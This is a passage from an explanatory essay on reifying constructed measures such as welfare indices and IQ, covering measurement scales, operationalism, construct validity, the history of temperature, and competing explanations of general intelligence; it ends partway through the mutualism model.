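# Treating a constructed measure as a real thing: reification, measures of welfare and Goodhart's law

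## What a constructed measure is, and what it means to reify one

A constructed measure is a number that people build, through a series of decisions, to represent something they cannot observe directly. Examples include the intelligence quotient, gross domestic product (the value of what an economy produces in a year) and national wellbeing scores. Governments, doctors and researchers rely on such numbers because they are easier to compare than descriptions. In time, many users begin to talk about the number as though it were a real quantity in a person or a country that would exist even if nobody had devised a way to measure it. Philosophers call this reification, from the Latin *res*, "thing".

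A construct is a concept that theorists define in order to measure it, such as intelligence or life satisfaction. Nobody observes a construct directly, so people infer its value from indicators they can observe, such as a test answer or a survey reply. Bollen (2002) points out in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences* that anyone who describes a worker as "efficient" or a student as "bright" is explaining what they see by something they do not see. A number's referent is the quantity it is supposed to measure. The referent of a thermometer reading, for example, is temperature. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of one that is harder to measure, as when a school inspector uses exam results in place of how much the pupils learned.

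### Building a measure

Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016), in *A Theory of Measurement*, divide the making of a measure into three steps. First, the makers characterise the concept by deciding what belongs to it. Second, they choose how to represent it, such as by a category, a ranking, a table of figures or a single score. Third, they set the procedures for assigning a value to a particular case, such as a patient or a country. The steps have to fit together, and each involves choices.

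A concept like age is easy to characterise because it has clear boundaries, which health, poverty and human welfare lack. Bradburn and colleagues call concepts of this second kind *Ballungen*, a term they take from the philosopher and sociologist Otto Neurath. The German word refers to a congested urban area with no clear boundary. "Disability", for example, may mean one thing in a policy goal and another in a psychological theory. Medical "quality of life" covers pain, mobility, depression, anxiety and more, and researchers choose among these according to the treatment they are testing. One team may measure mobility to test a neurological drug while another measures pain to test a painkiller, and both can then report better quality of life even though they measured different things.

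Some researchers avoid the problem by defining the concept by the procedure used to measure it, so that IQ "is just what IQ tests measure". But then anyone who proposes a new test must show that it gives the same values as the old one before claiming to measure the same quantity, and it is hard to say what would count as an improvement.

When deciding how to represent a loose concept, the makers of a measure can keep one precise part of it and discard the rest, or they can report a table of indicators. A table preserves detail but leaves many comparisons unsettled. Bradburn and colleagues hold that for a large group of European countries with mixed results across indicators, there "simply is no fact of the matter" about which population is healthier. Adding the indicators into one index produces a complete ranking, but somebody has to choose the weights, a choice they call "sometimes downright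 arbitrary". Their example is the Hamilton scale for depression, which runs from 0 to 52. A patient can get up to six points for insomnia, four for fidgeting and four for suicidality. On those items, someone who has attempted suicide may score the same as a restless person who sleeps a little badly, and a plain sedative might lower the total.

Even after an instrument gives a reading, people must still choose how to classify it. The American Heart Association long treated blood pressure below about 140 over 90 as normal. In 2003 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute lowered the threshold to 120 over 80. Under the new threshold, a person at 130 over 85 no longer had normal blood pressure, even though nothing in their body had changed.

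### What the numbers can report

Representation also raises the mathematical question of which features of the numbers correspond to anything in the objects. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years on whether human sensation can be measured, and its 19 members were as divided at the end as at the start. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that they were disagreeing about the meaning of the word "measurement". He proposed that measurement is the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules, and that different rules give different scales. He distinguished the scales by how far one can change the numbers and still represent the objects equally well.

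| Scale | What the numbers report | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | any one-to-one swap of labels | numbers on football players |
| Ordinal | order | any function that preserves order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | order and the size of differences | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | temperature in Centigrade |
| Ratio | order, differences and ratios | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | length |

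Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal, meaning that the sizes of differences on them carry information. Readers can still infer more from a scale than it supports. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, and 140 is not twice 86.

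Ordinal scales cause more trouble because people tend to average them. Suppose one pair of objects scores 0 and 9 on an ordinal scale and another pair scores 4 and 4. The first pair has the higher mean, 4.5 against 4. Replacing every score with its square root preserves the order but changes the means to 1.5 and 2, so the second pair now has the higher mean. Stevens thought that most scales psychologists used were ordinal and that, strictly speaking, nobody should compute means on them. He did not want to forbid the practice, because it often led to fruitful results, but he advised caution about the conclusions.

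### Reification and its neighbours

The best-known account of the error is in *Science and the Modern World*, where the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead (1925) named it the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", meaning the mistake of treating the abstract as concrete. His main example was physics. Seventeenth-century scientists described nature as bits of matter, each at a definite place at a definite instant. They left out colour, sound and scent in order to calculate, and their calculations were very successful. Thinkers of the period then mistook the omission for a fact about nature, concluding that nature itself has no colour, sound or scent and that the scent of a rose belongs to the human mind. Whitehead found this "quite unbelievable".

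Statisticians also use "reify" in a narrower sense. An analyst can take the results of many tests and compute a factor, a quantity that summarises how the scores rise and fall together. The analyst names the factor, "verbal ability" for instance, and people then treat it as something they have measured directly. The computation will usually produce a factor wherever scores are correlated, so it takes separate evidence to show that the name describes anything in the test-takers.

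Whitehead accepted that "you cannot think without abstractions" and asked only that people keep revising the ones they use. An economist can sum up a country in one figure without committing a fallacy, as long as she remembers what she left out. She commits one if she draws a conclusion that would follow only if the figure named something that exists apart from her summary, for example that it causes the indicators she added up to get it.

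Measurement error is also different from reification. On the realist view of measurement, one of several that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, error is the difference between a quantity's real value and its measured value. If a bathroom scale reads two kilos too high, the reading is wrong, but its owner is not reifying anything, because the weight is real. An analyst can also compute an index correctly and then reify it. Talking about an index's "margin of error" can encourage reification, because it suggests that the index estimates a true value, when the only uncertainty may be in the data used to compute it.

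Reification is also easy to confuse with using a bad proxy. Bradburn and colleagues describe a trial of intensive blood sugar control in diabetics, in which a combined outcome that included sudden death, heart attack and stroke fell by 12%. Most of the improvement came from fewer referrals for laser treatment of the retina, and the number of patients who lost vision did not change significantly. A doctor who reads the 12% as a cut in heart attacks has relied on a bad proxy, and can correct the mistake by looking at heart attacks. If the doctor instead reads it as a 12% fall in a single quantity called diabetic harm, they have reified the combined outcome, and a better instrument can help only if such a quantity exists. Proxies also tend to stop tracking the goal once people use them as targets, which is known as Goodhart's law.

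A constructed measure can be accurate and useful. Minutes after a birth, a midwife or doctor rates the baby's breathing, heart rate, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and adds the five ratings into an Apgar score between 0 and 10. The score is constructed because people chose the five signs and decided to count them equally. It still helps staff see how well the newborn came through delivery, and they can use it without supposing that it detects a single quantity that exists inside the baby.

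### Two regions

Suppose a government wants to know which of two regions has higher welfare, meaning that life goes better for the people there. Its statisticians score each region from 0 to 100 on income, health and social ties, then take a weighted average of the scores.

| Region | Income | Health | Social ties | Index, equal weights | Index, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 68 |
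| B | 55 | 70 | 65 | 63.3 | 60 |

With equal weights, B leads A by 63.3 to 60. With a weight of 0.6 on income and 0.2 on each of the others, A leads by 68 to 60. If the statisticians always split the remaining weight evenly between health and social ties, A overtakes B when income's weight passes about 0.41. Both rankings are calculated correctly, and supporters of either can accept all six scores. This leaves the question of what fact, if any, makes one ranking right.

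In their *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre call weights "essentially value judgements" and point out that this includes equal weights, which look neutral. The weights in a weighted average determine how much a point on one indicator is worth relative to a point on another. Equal weights make a point of income worth a point of health, and the other set makes it worth three. The result of equal weighting also depends on how the statisticians divide the subject into indicators. If they split income into earnings and savings, and the regions score 80 and 55 on each, there are four equally weighted indicators, and A now wins by 65 to 61.25.

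The 0 to 100 scores also depend on a hidden choice, the range of values each scale covers. The Joint Research Centre's *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing* gives a similar example with two people, one who earns 50,000 euros and has a health score of 70, and another who earns 40,000 euros and has a health score of 100. If the income scale runs from 0 to 100,000 euros and the weights are equal, the healthier person leads by 0.7 to 0.6, and a point of health counts for as much as 1,000 euros. If the income scale runs from 30,000 to 50,000 euros instead, the richer person leads by 0.85 to 0.75, and a point of health counts for only 200 euros, even though the weights are the same.

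*Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Wellbeing* (Decancq and Lugo, 2013) surveys eight methods for choosing weights and sorts them into data-driven, normative and hybrid. A data-driven method can base its weights on how the indicators vary together across regions, but that pattern need not match what matters in people's lives. Weights can also be based on residents' own priorities, but residents disagree about these. The OECD's Better Life Index allows for such disagreement by letting each user set the weights on its 11 dimensions, so it doesn't produce a single ranking. In an earlier version of their survey, Decancq and Lugo concluded that whoever sets the weights is making a value judgement about what wellbeing is.

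The facts still limit the possible rankings. If B had scored 85 on income, it would have led on all three indicators and ranked first under any set of positive weights. Bradburn and colleagues think a partial ordering of this kind is usually the most one can expect from a loosely bounded concept. Someone who believes there is a true rate of exchange between income and health in a good life will answer that one of the two rankings is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which, so the dispute depends on what makes a quantity real.

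The OECD and the Joint Research Centre say that the lack of an objective way to set weights need not invalidate an index, provided that its makers work transparently. This is a sensible rule for using an index, since a government with one fund to allocate may need some ranking. But publishing the weights only shows which judgement the statisticians made. An official who announces that B scores 3.3 points higher on an equally weighted index is reporting a calculation, whereas announcing that B's people enjoy 3.3 more points of welfare implies that the number refers to something beyond the index, and the official should then explain what that is.

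A constructed measure is a hard case when people agree that it is useful but dispute what it measures. Length causes little trouble because hardly anyone disputes what a ruler measures, and the makers of a useless index could simply drop it. Welfare scores are a hard case because officials want a figure for how well people's lives are going, but economists and philosophers still disagree about what that figure would measure.

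## When a measured quantity counts as real

Nearly everyone accepts that temperature is a real quantity and that the number on a footballer's shirt is only a label. People disagree about whether intelligence and welfare are real quantities, partly because they disagree about what should count as one. Physicists, psychologists and philosophers have proposed several tests. Temperature is a good case to try them on, because the first people to build thermometers could not say exactly what they were measuring.

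### The concept as the procedure

The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, where existing gauges all broke down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that he had to devise new gauges as he went, which gave him good reason to ask what "pressure" meant where nobody could measure it. Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, answered that a concept is "synonymous with a corresponding set of operations", a view now called operationalism. On this view, the length of a house is the number of times someone can lay a rod end to end along it. A surveyor who measures a large estate by sighting angles uses beams of light instead and is, strictly speaking, measuring something that needs another name. Bridgman tolerated the shared name "length" only because nobody had yet found a numerical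 difference between the two procedures.

A strict operationalist holds that it is meaningless to ask whether length exists apart from the ways of measuring it. On this view, any repeatable procedure defines a quantity, so a welfare index with a published formula would count as one.

The main objection is that a procedure that defines its own concept can never be wrong. In the 18th century the English potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which were hot enough to vaporise mercury and melt glass. He noticed that clay shrinks when heated strongly, and he built a scale on the assumption that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, his air furnace came out at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Frederic Daniell later disputed some of his other results, including one that put the melting point of silver at four and a half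 times the temperature of red heat. Daniell pointed out that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, and that melting it takes far too little extra fuel and draught for so large a difference. He was relying on what every chemist knew about fires and crucibles, which was not itself a way of measuring temperature. The word "temperature" therefore already meant more than any one procedure.

The philosopher Carl Hempel added that operationalism would leave science with a separate concept for every instrument, whereas scientists want a few concepts connected by many laws. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his formula went too far "when taken out of context".

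### A structure that numbers can mirror

The representational theory of measurement puts the requirement on the objects. Numbers can represent an attribute only if relations among the objects match relations among the numbers. If φ(a) is the number assigned to rod a, a scale of length has to satisfy two conditions:

- a is at least as long as b exactly when φ(a) ≥ φ(b);
- φ(a joined end to end with b) = φ(a) + φ(b).

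Whether rods behave in this way is a matter of fact. If, for example, joining a to b gave a different length from joining b to a, no such scale would exist. Temperature does not satisfy the second condition, because pouring together two buckets of water at 40 degrees does not produce water at 80 degrees. The physicist Norman Campbell argued that sensations could not be measured in this basic way, because nobody can lay one sensation end to end with another.

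In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that researchers can find an additive structure without physically combining the things they measure. Suppose a woman chooses among rewards that differ in size and delay. One condition is that if she prefers £20 to £10 when both arrive today, she also prefers the £20 when both arrive in a month. If her choices meet this and some stricter conditions, a researcher can assign numbers to the sizes and delays so that their sums rank the rewards as she does.

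Tests like this can fail, and the psychologist Joel Michell complains that his colleagues seldom run them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that they assume mental attributes are quantities and use a definition of measurement loose enough to hide the omission. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) quotes a report in a leading journal that people in poorer countries who received cash "gained three times more happiness" than recipients in richer ones. This claim makes sense only if happiness, like length, has meaningful ratios, and Pedersen and colleagues know of no evidence that it does.

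Borsboom and Mellenbergh replied to Michell that some statistical models do test for quantity indirectly. The simplest is the Rasch model, which relates a person's ability θ and a question's difficulty b to the probability p of a correct answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly, and someone one unit more able has a chance of about 73%. When two people answer the same question, its difficulty cancels out of the gap between their log odds, so that gap should be the same on every question. Real answers can contradict this prediction. If they fit it, researchers have some evidence that the questions measure a quantity, but they still have to find out which one.

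The representational theory works best where people can inspect the attribute without the instrument. They can compare the lengths of two rods by setting them side by side, but they can't compare two people's anxiety this way. A researcher checking whether test scores represent anxiety can only compare the scores with other signs of it. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, defends the theory by describing its purpose as encoding empirical findings in symbols from which others can recover them. This is a reasonable account of the mathematics, but it does not show how to establish that an attribute exists when the test is the only evidence for it.

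### Attributes that cause their scores

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out a method called construct validation, which grew out of the work of a committee of the American Psychological Association. According to the passage quoted in Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019), testers need this method whenever they interpret a test as measuring a quality, or construct, that is not "operationally defined". They state a theory of how the construct relates to other constructs and to behaviour, and then check whether the scores fit it. If the theory of anxiety predicts that people become more anxious before an operation, their scores on an anxiety test should rise then. Cronbach and Meehl called the laws that make up such a theory a nomological network, and held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network.

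Few constructs had a theory strong enough for this. By 1980 Cronbach was complaining that a typical validation report had become "an unordered array of correlations" with other tests and demographic facts.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much shorter definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid by this definition because hotter water makes the mercury expand. McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, describes two ways a test can fail. The attribute may exist but not cause the scores, or it may not exist at all. Borsboom and colleagues concluded that researchers should spend less effort on how an attribute correlates with others and more on how it produces the score. For a vocabulary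 test, that would mean explaining how knowing more words leads someone to choose more right answers.

A causal definition also handles abandoned theories better. Chemists once believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. *The end of construct validity* points out that, if validity depends on the theory accepted at the time, measures of phlogiston "were valid" until chemists refuted the theory. On the causal definition they were never valid, because there was no phlogiston to cause the readings.

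The causal definition states what has to be true but gives testers no way to find out whether it is. The statistical models they use also support a narrower causal claim than many people suppose. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that such models make sense only if the hidden variable is real, but that a model of differences between people does not describe causes inside any one of them. Differences in ability may explain why Anna outscores Ben even if no single quantity in Anna's head produces her answers. To show that a single quantity does produce them, researchers would have to model what happens within each person.

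In practice, psychologists may not keep to either standard. Uher (2021), in *Psychometrics is not measurement*, accuses them of switching between two incompatible frameworks. According to Uher, they build their variables by statistical operations, as an operationalist might, and then discuss the results as if they had measured something that already existed. If Uher is right, psychologists can reify a variable between the methods and discussion sections of a paper without anyone having argued that it is real.

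### How temperature became a quantity

Physicists once faced the same difficulty with temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang, who describes how they overcame it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), calls it the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek *nomos*, "law". Nobody can observe temperature directly, so an experimenter observes something else, such as the height of a column of mercury, and infers the temperature from a law that connects the two. To test the law, she would have to compare heights with temperatures, but she can't infer the temperatures until she trusts the law.

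An instrument maker could mark a tube 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, then divide the space between the marks evenly. Thermometers made this way with different fluids agreed at 0 and 100 but disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol thermometer read about 44 and a water thermometer about 26. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people chose one as the standard.

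In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers without knowing any true temperatures. An object has only one temperature at a time, so all thermometers of an accurate type must agree. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass and found that at high temperatures they differed by several degrees, because each kind of glass expanded differently. Thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed closely, so he adopted air as his standard. His comparisons showed, without assuming any theory of heat, that the mercury thermometers could not all be right. He knew they did not prove the air thermometers right, since those might all share an error.

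The next correction came from William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who used the theory of heat engines to define a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. He and James Joule then measured the small temperature changes in gases expanding through a porous plug, and physicists could use these measurements to calculate how far a gas thermometer departs from Thomson's scale. Joule and Thomson had to use ordinary thermometers for the experiments, so they relied on the old standard while correcting it. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. It had begun when people who could only feel that one thing was hotter than another built instruments that mostly agreed with touch, and then trusted the instruments when the two disagreed.

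Chang and Eran Tal, another philosopher of measurement, conclude that scientists can justify a claim to have measured a quantity by showing that instruments, theory and observation come to agree as each is used to correct the others. On this coherentist view, scientists do not need an unquestionable starting point.

Bridgman, despite his operationalism, had a similar standard. He called a construct physically real only if it connected with phenomena other than the ones that defined it. Chemists invented the atom to explain why elements combine in constant proportions by weight, and for a long time they had no other evidence for it. Physicists came to believe in atoms as independent evidence accumulated. Bridgman denied the electric field the same status because he knew of no way to detect a field except by putting a charge in it and observing the force, which is how physicists define the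 field.

Temperature easily meets this standard, but the index of income, health and social ties for regions A and B does not, because the regions' ranking changed with the weights.

| | Temperature | The index for regions A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent routes | Gas, mercury and electrical thermometers work by different processes and agree once corrected | Every version uses the same six scores, and versions with different weights can disagree |
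| Correction | Theory shows how far a thermometer errs and in which direction | No observation of the regions shows that a weight is too high |
| Effects | Differences in temperature make heat flow | The total changes nothing in a region unless someone acts on it |
| Zero | Theory fixes an absolute zero | The statisticians choose where each scale begins |
| New territory | Physicists can extend the scale beyond the range of any one thermometer | Each new indicator needs a new decision about weights |

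A theory can fit well with its instruments for years and still be false, so coherence is not proof. Physicists explained a good deal about heat with caloric, a supposed fluid that they later abandoned. Agreement between two instruments also doesn't establish what they measure. Pedersen and colleagues describe someone who weighs stacks of identical blocks on a balance and measures their heights with a ruler. The two sets of readings rise together, even though mass and height are different quantities.

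Tal argues that when two procedures give different results, the evidence often doesn't settle whether one of them is inaccurate or they measure different quantities. In a cold room, a metal rail feels colder than a wooden one, although a thermometer gives the same reading for both. One could describe the hand as a poor thermometer or as a fair detector of how fast heat leaves the skin. Physicists can choose between these descriptions because they have a theory of how heat moves. If a satisfaction survey and an index of living conditions rank two countries differently, nobody has a comparable theory to show whether one is a faulty measure of welfare or each is a sound measure of a different quantity.

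### From a good prediction to a real thing

Defenders of psychological constructs often appeal to something simpler than a history of mutual correction, namely that their tests predict what people will do. Charles Spearman argued in this style for general intelligence in 1904. In 1992 Robert McCrae and Oliver John used it for the "Big Five" model, which describes personality by five traits such as extraversion. If the traits were not real, they wrote, it would be hard to see "how cognitive fictions can explain real-life outcomes". The philosopher Kino Zhao, in *Measuring the non-existent*, identifies this as an inference to the best explanation. Written out in full, it runs:

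1. Scores on the test predict outcomes, such as how well people do at work.
2. A test that predicts in this way is valid, and its validity needs an explanation.
3. A valid test accurately captures something that exists independently of the test.
4. The best explanation of the test's success is therefore that the construct exists and the test measures it.
5. So there is good reason to believe that the construct exists.

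The first premise is often true, but it is not enough to support the conclusion. Pedersen and colleagues imagine a one-question survey that asks how many Beach Boys records a person has bought. The answers would correlate with age and so help to predict arthritis and heart disease, yet nobody would infer that people have a "Beach-Boy-Health Index" inside them. A realist can correctly reply that something real, namely age, explains the prediction. But successful prediction shows only that something lies behind the scores. We need other evidence to show that this is a single thing, or that it is the thing the test is named after.

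Zhao mainly objects to the step from the second premise to the third, where the word "valid" changes meaning. A test is valid in the thick sense if it truthfully describes something in the world, and in the thin sense if it serves a particular purpose. The 2014 edition of the professional standards for American testing defines validity by how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a proposed use, and it rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test". Testers who have shown only that scores are useful have shown validity in the thin sense, so they cannot draw conclusions that require the thick sense.

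Much ordinary testing doesn't require a quantity to be real in the thick sense. A company that surveys its customers before changing a service can judge the survey by whether profits rise as its designers promised, without settling whether each customer contains a definite amount of satisfaction. A measure may also fit the world well because people have changed the world to suit it, rather than because it was an accurate description. German foresters, for example, developed standard techniques for calculating a forest's timber yield, and then planted forests that were easier to count.

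The education researcher Lorrie Shepard adds a moral reason for keeping the two senses apart. Testers have taught courts and officials to use "validity" in decisions that affect people's lives. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that used intelligence tests to select people for better jobs, because such tests should assess people for the job and not in general. Shepard argues that testers who asked judges to accept usefulness for a purpose as the standard cannot later change what the word means.

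Her best-known example is the Medical College Admission Test, which American medical schools use to select students. Suppose the test identifies good future medical students, and applicants then drop humanities courses for science courses to raise their scores. The scores may now be a worse guide to who will do well. Anyone who takes usefulness as the sign of thick validity can describe this change in two ways, both awkward. They can say the test has become less valid, but it is unclear why its relation to an independently existing attribute should have changed. Or they can say it was never valid, even though it had passed the same kind of check that testers use for almost every test. The thin view avoids this problem because it allows a test to be valid for a use at one time and invalid for it later.

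A causal realist can reply that measurement and prediction are separate. Perhaps the test has always measured knowledge of science, and the connection between knowing science and becoming a good doctor has weakened. But if a test can stop predicting well and still measure the same attribute, then its predictive success was never good evidence of what it measured. The argument from prediction to existence then fails on the thick view too.

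Zhao proposes a "validity-first" view, which reverses the usual order. Testers should first establish that a test works for a stated purpose. If several tests work, researchers may look for a theory that explains why, and the theory may include constructs, causes or quantities. They should claim that these exist only if the theory proves powerful enough by the standards scientists apply to other things they cannot observe. On this view, bolder claims need more evidence, and a useful test need not measure anything.

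Denny Borsboom and Keith Markus worry that those who give up truth as a condition of validity lose their hold on reality. Someone who had only a record of the admissions test's usefulness would learn of the problem after the scores had begun to mislead. If they also knew what produced the scores, they might have foreseen that extra science courses would raise them without making better doctors. Zhao allows theories about what produces scores, but asks that they come after evidence of usefulness and have their own support. A ministry that has checked that a welfare index helps it allocate one fund therefore has a reason to keep using it for that fund. The ministry needs to know why the index worked before it applies the index to a different decision or rewards regions for raising it.

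## General intelligence: a summary score treated as a cause

The best-known accusation of reification concerns general intelligence. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that psychologists had computed a summary of people's test scores, named it intelligence, and then treated it as a thing in the head that causes the scores. His opponents replied that general intelligence is among the most secure findings in psychology. Although the two sides largely agree about how the scores behave, they disagree about whether a single quantity produces them.

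### Reflective and formative models

In a reflective model, one hidden quantity causes all the indicators. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a set of mediocre thermometers read in many different places. The readings rise and fall together because temperature affects every thermometer, so a factor computed from the readings will represent temperature. In a formative model, the quantity is only a weighted summary of the indicators and causes none of them. A stock market index, for example, summarises share prices but does not make the companies prosper.

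The two models differ in whether changing the indicators changes what is measured. Someone measuring temperature can replace one thermometer with another, or add ten more to reduce the error, and still be measuring temperature. But if statisticians replace social ties with air quality in a regional welfare index, they have made an index of something else.

The reflective model predicts how measurements should correlate. If temperature is the only thing the thermometers have in common, then among places with the same temperature, the remaining differences between readings should be unrelated errors. A formative model makes no such prediction, because statisticians can add income to health whether or not the two are correlated.

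### From correlated tests to g

The case for a reflective model of intelligence began with *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), in which the English psychologist Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test or school subject tended to do well on others. Psychologists have since found this pattern, called the positive manifold, in almost every set of mental tests they have tried.

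Spearman attributed the pattern to a single quantity, now known as g. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, describes the original theory. A pupil's mark in English is the sum of a general part that contributes to every subject, a part specific to English, and random noise. If x_j is a person's score on test j, on a scale where every test has the same average and spread, the theory is

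x_j = λ_j g + e_j

The number λ_j, called a loading, states how strongly test j depends on g. The term e_j covers everything peculiar to that test. Since the e terms are unrelated to g and to one another, two tests j and k can correlate only through g, and their correlation is

r_jk = λ_j λ_k

This equation can turn out to be false. Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The first two then correlate at 0.72 and the last two at 0.42, and the product of these correlations is about 0.30. Pairing the tests in either of the other two ways gives the same product (0.63 × 0.48 or 0.54 × 0.56). If the three products differed in real scores by more than chance could explain, a single factor could not account for the scores.

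Spearman's data fitted his theory well, but larger and more varied sets of tests did not. Some tests remained correlated after researchers allowed for g, and Shalizi considers the original theory thoroughly refuted. Psychologists responded by adding factors for narrower abilities, such as verbal or spatial ability, and many now place g above these in a hierarchy. The blog essay *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a reply to Shalizi, gives a typical result. The psychologist John Carroll fitted g and nine narrower factors to the 29 parts of the Woodcock-Johnson intelligence test, and g accounted for 59% of the variance that the ten factors explained.

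### Why positive correlations give a large first component

Such percentages look like evidence for a powerful common cause. To see why they are weaker evidence than they appear, take three tests that all correlate with one another at 0.5:

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Test B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Test C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each score has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, under the rule that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Here the three weights are equal, at 1/√3 each. The variance of the sum, which mathematicians call the largest eigenvalue of the table, is

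(3 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 3 = 2

The first component therefore carries two thirds of the total variance. The calculation uses only the correlations, so the answer would be the same whatever had produced them. For n tests that all correlate at r, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)r, so ten tests correlating at 0.5 have a first component with 55% of the variance. By a theorem of matrix algebra, the first component gives every test a positive weight when every correlation is positive, so a positive manifold always yields a general component.

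A principal component is formative because it is a weighted total of the scores, whereas Spearman's factor is reflective because in his equation g produces the scores. Researchers often use the two methods interchangeably. Spearman's equation fits the three tests above exactly, with loadings of about 0.71, but this fit is poor evidence for the equation because an analyst who can choose three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations.

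To find out how large a factor can appear by chance, Shalizi had a computer generate random positive correlations among five imaginary tests. Over a thousand trials, a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. For real intelligence tests, Shalizi says the figure is usually between a quarter and two thirds, most often around a third.

### Tests that share abilities

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that real correlations between test scores need not come from a single common cause. In his sampling model, each test draws on many independent abilities, and scores correlate because any two tests share some of these abilities.

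For example, suppose that memory, vocabulary and spatial skill vary equally and are unrelated. Test A adds up memory and vocabulary, test B vocabulary and spatial skill, and test C spatial skill and memory. Any two tests share one ability, so they correlate at 0.5. This gives the same table as above, with a first component that accounts for two thirds of the variance, even though no ability contributes to all three tests.

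Shalizi simulated a much larger version with 11 tests, the number in one edition of the Wechsler intelligence scale. For each test, the computer chose between 1 and 500 abilities from a common pool of 500, then added between 1 and 500 abilities that no other test used. This made 2,766 abilities, all independent of one another. Shalizi gave 1,000 simulated people random amounts of each ability, added these up with a little noise to get test scores, and ran a standard factor analysis.

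A single factor described 48% of the variance, and the tests' loadings on it ranged from 0.42 to 0.96. A statistical check found no sign that more factors were needed. Yet only three of the 2,766 abilities contributed to all 11 tests, and none of the three had much influence on any score. Over a thousand repetitions, the share of variance described by a single factor averaged 29%, which is lower than in the first run but still within the range Shalizi gives for real tests.

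Shalizi does not offer this as a serious theory of thinking. He concedes that it imitates a single factor too well, since real tests such as the Wechsler fail the check that the simulated scores passed. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected to sampling as a theory of the mind. Repeating digits forwards and backwards must draw on many of the same abilities, yet the two correlate only modestly, while some tests that look different correlate strongly. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and spare another that normally goes with it, which is odd if the two share many elements. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) doubt that all these findings are robust, and point to a newer sampling model that predicts more specific patterns of correlation.

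Even if these objections showed that the sampling model is false, we still could not infer a single cause from a large factor, because a counterexample only has to be possible. More correlations of the same kind cannot decide between sampling and a single cause either, because sampling can imitate the correlations of a factor model as closely as we like (Shalizi's notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, 2010).

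### Abilities that help one another grow

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) describes a second way the pattern could arise without a common cause. In its mutualism model, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others to develop. For example, a child with a better short-term memory can learn better strategies for solving problems, and those strategies make short-term memory more efficient.

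The mathematics comes from ecology, where biologists use it for species that benefit from one another's presence. Van der Maas and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a survey of lakes in which water quality, plant life and fish numbers all correlate. A biologist would not need to suppose that each lake contains some amount of a general lake factor, since the parts of an ecosystem affect one another. If x_i is the level of ability i, its growth over time is

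dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_{j≠i} M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

The first term describes ordinary growth. The ability develops at a speed set by a_i, and without help it would level off at K_i, a limit that depends on the person's resources for that ability. The second term adds the help it gets from every other ability j, where M_ij is the strength of the help. Growth stops when

x_i = K_i + Σ_{j≠i} M_ij x_j

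An adult's level of each ability is therefore its own limit plus a contribution from all the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 16 abilities in 1,000 people under three sets of assumptions.

| Limits K | Help between abilities | Correlations between abilities | Factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| unrelated | none | near 0 | none |
| correlated at 0.5 | none | about 0.5 | one |
| unrelated | 0.05 between every pair | about 0.5 | one |

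The middle row stands for the usual theory of g, in which the limits rise and fall together because of something they have in common. The last row has nothing of the sort, but the factor analysis looks almost the same. Solving the equation for the last row shows why. If T is the sum of a person's 16 limits, then

x_i = (K_i + 0.2T) / 1.05

Every ability depends on T, so people with a high T tend to be good at everything, and the correlation between any two abilities is 0.51.

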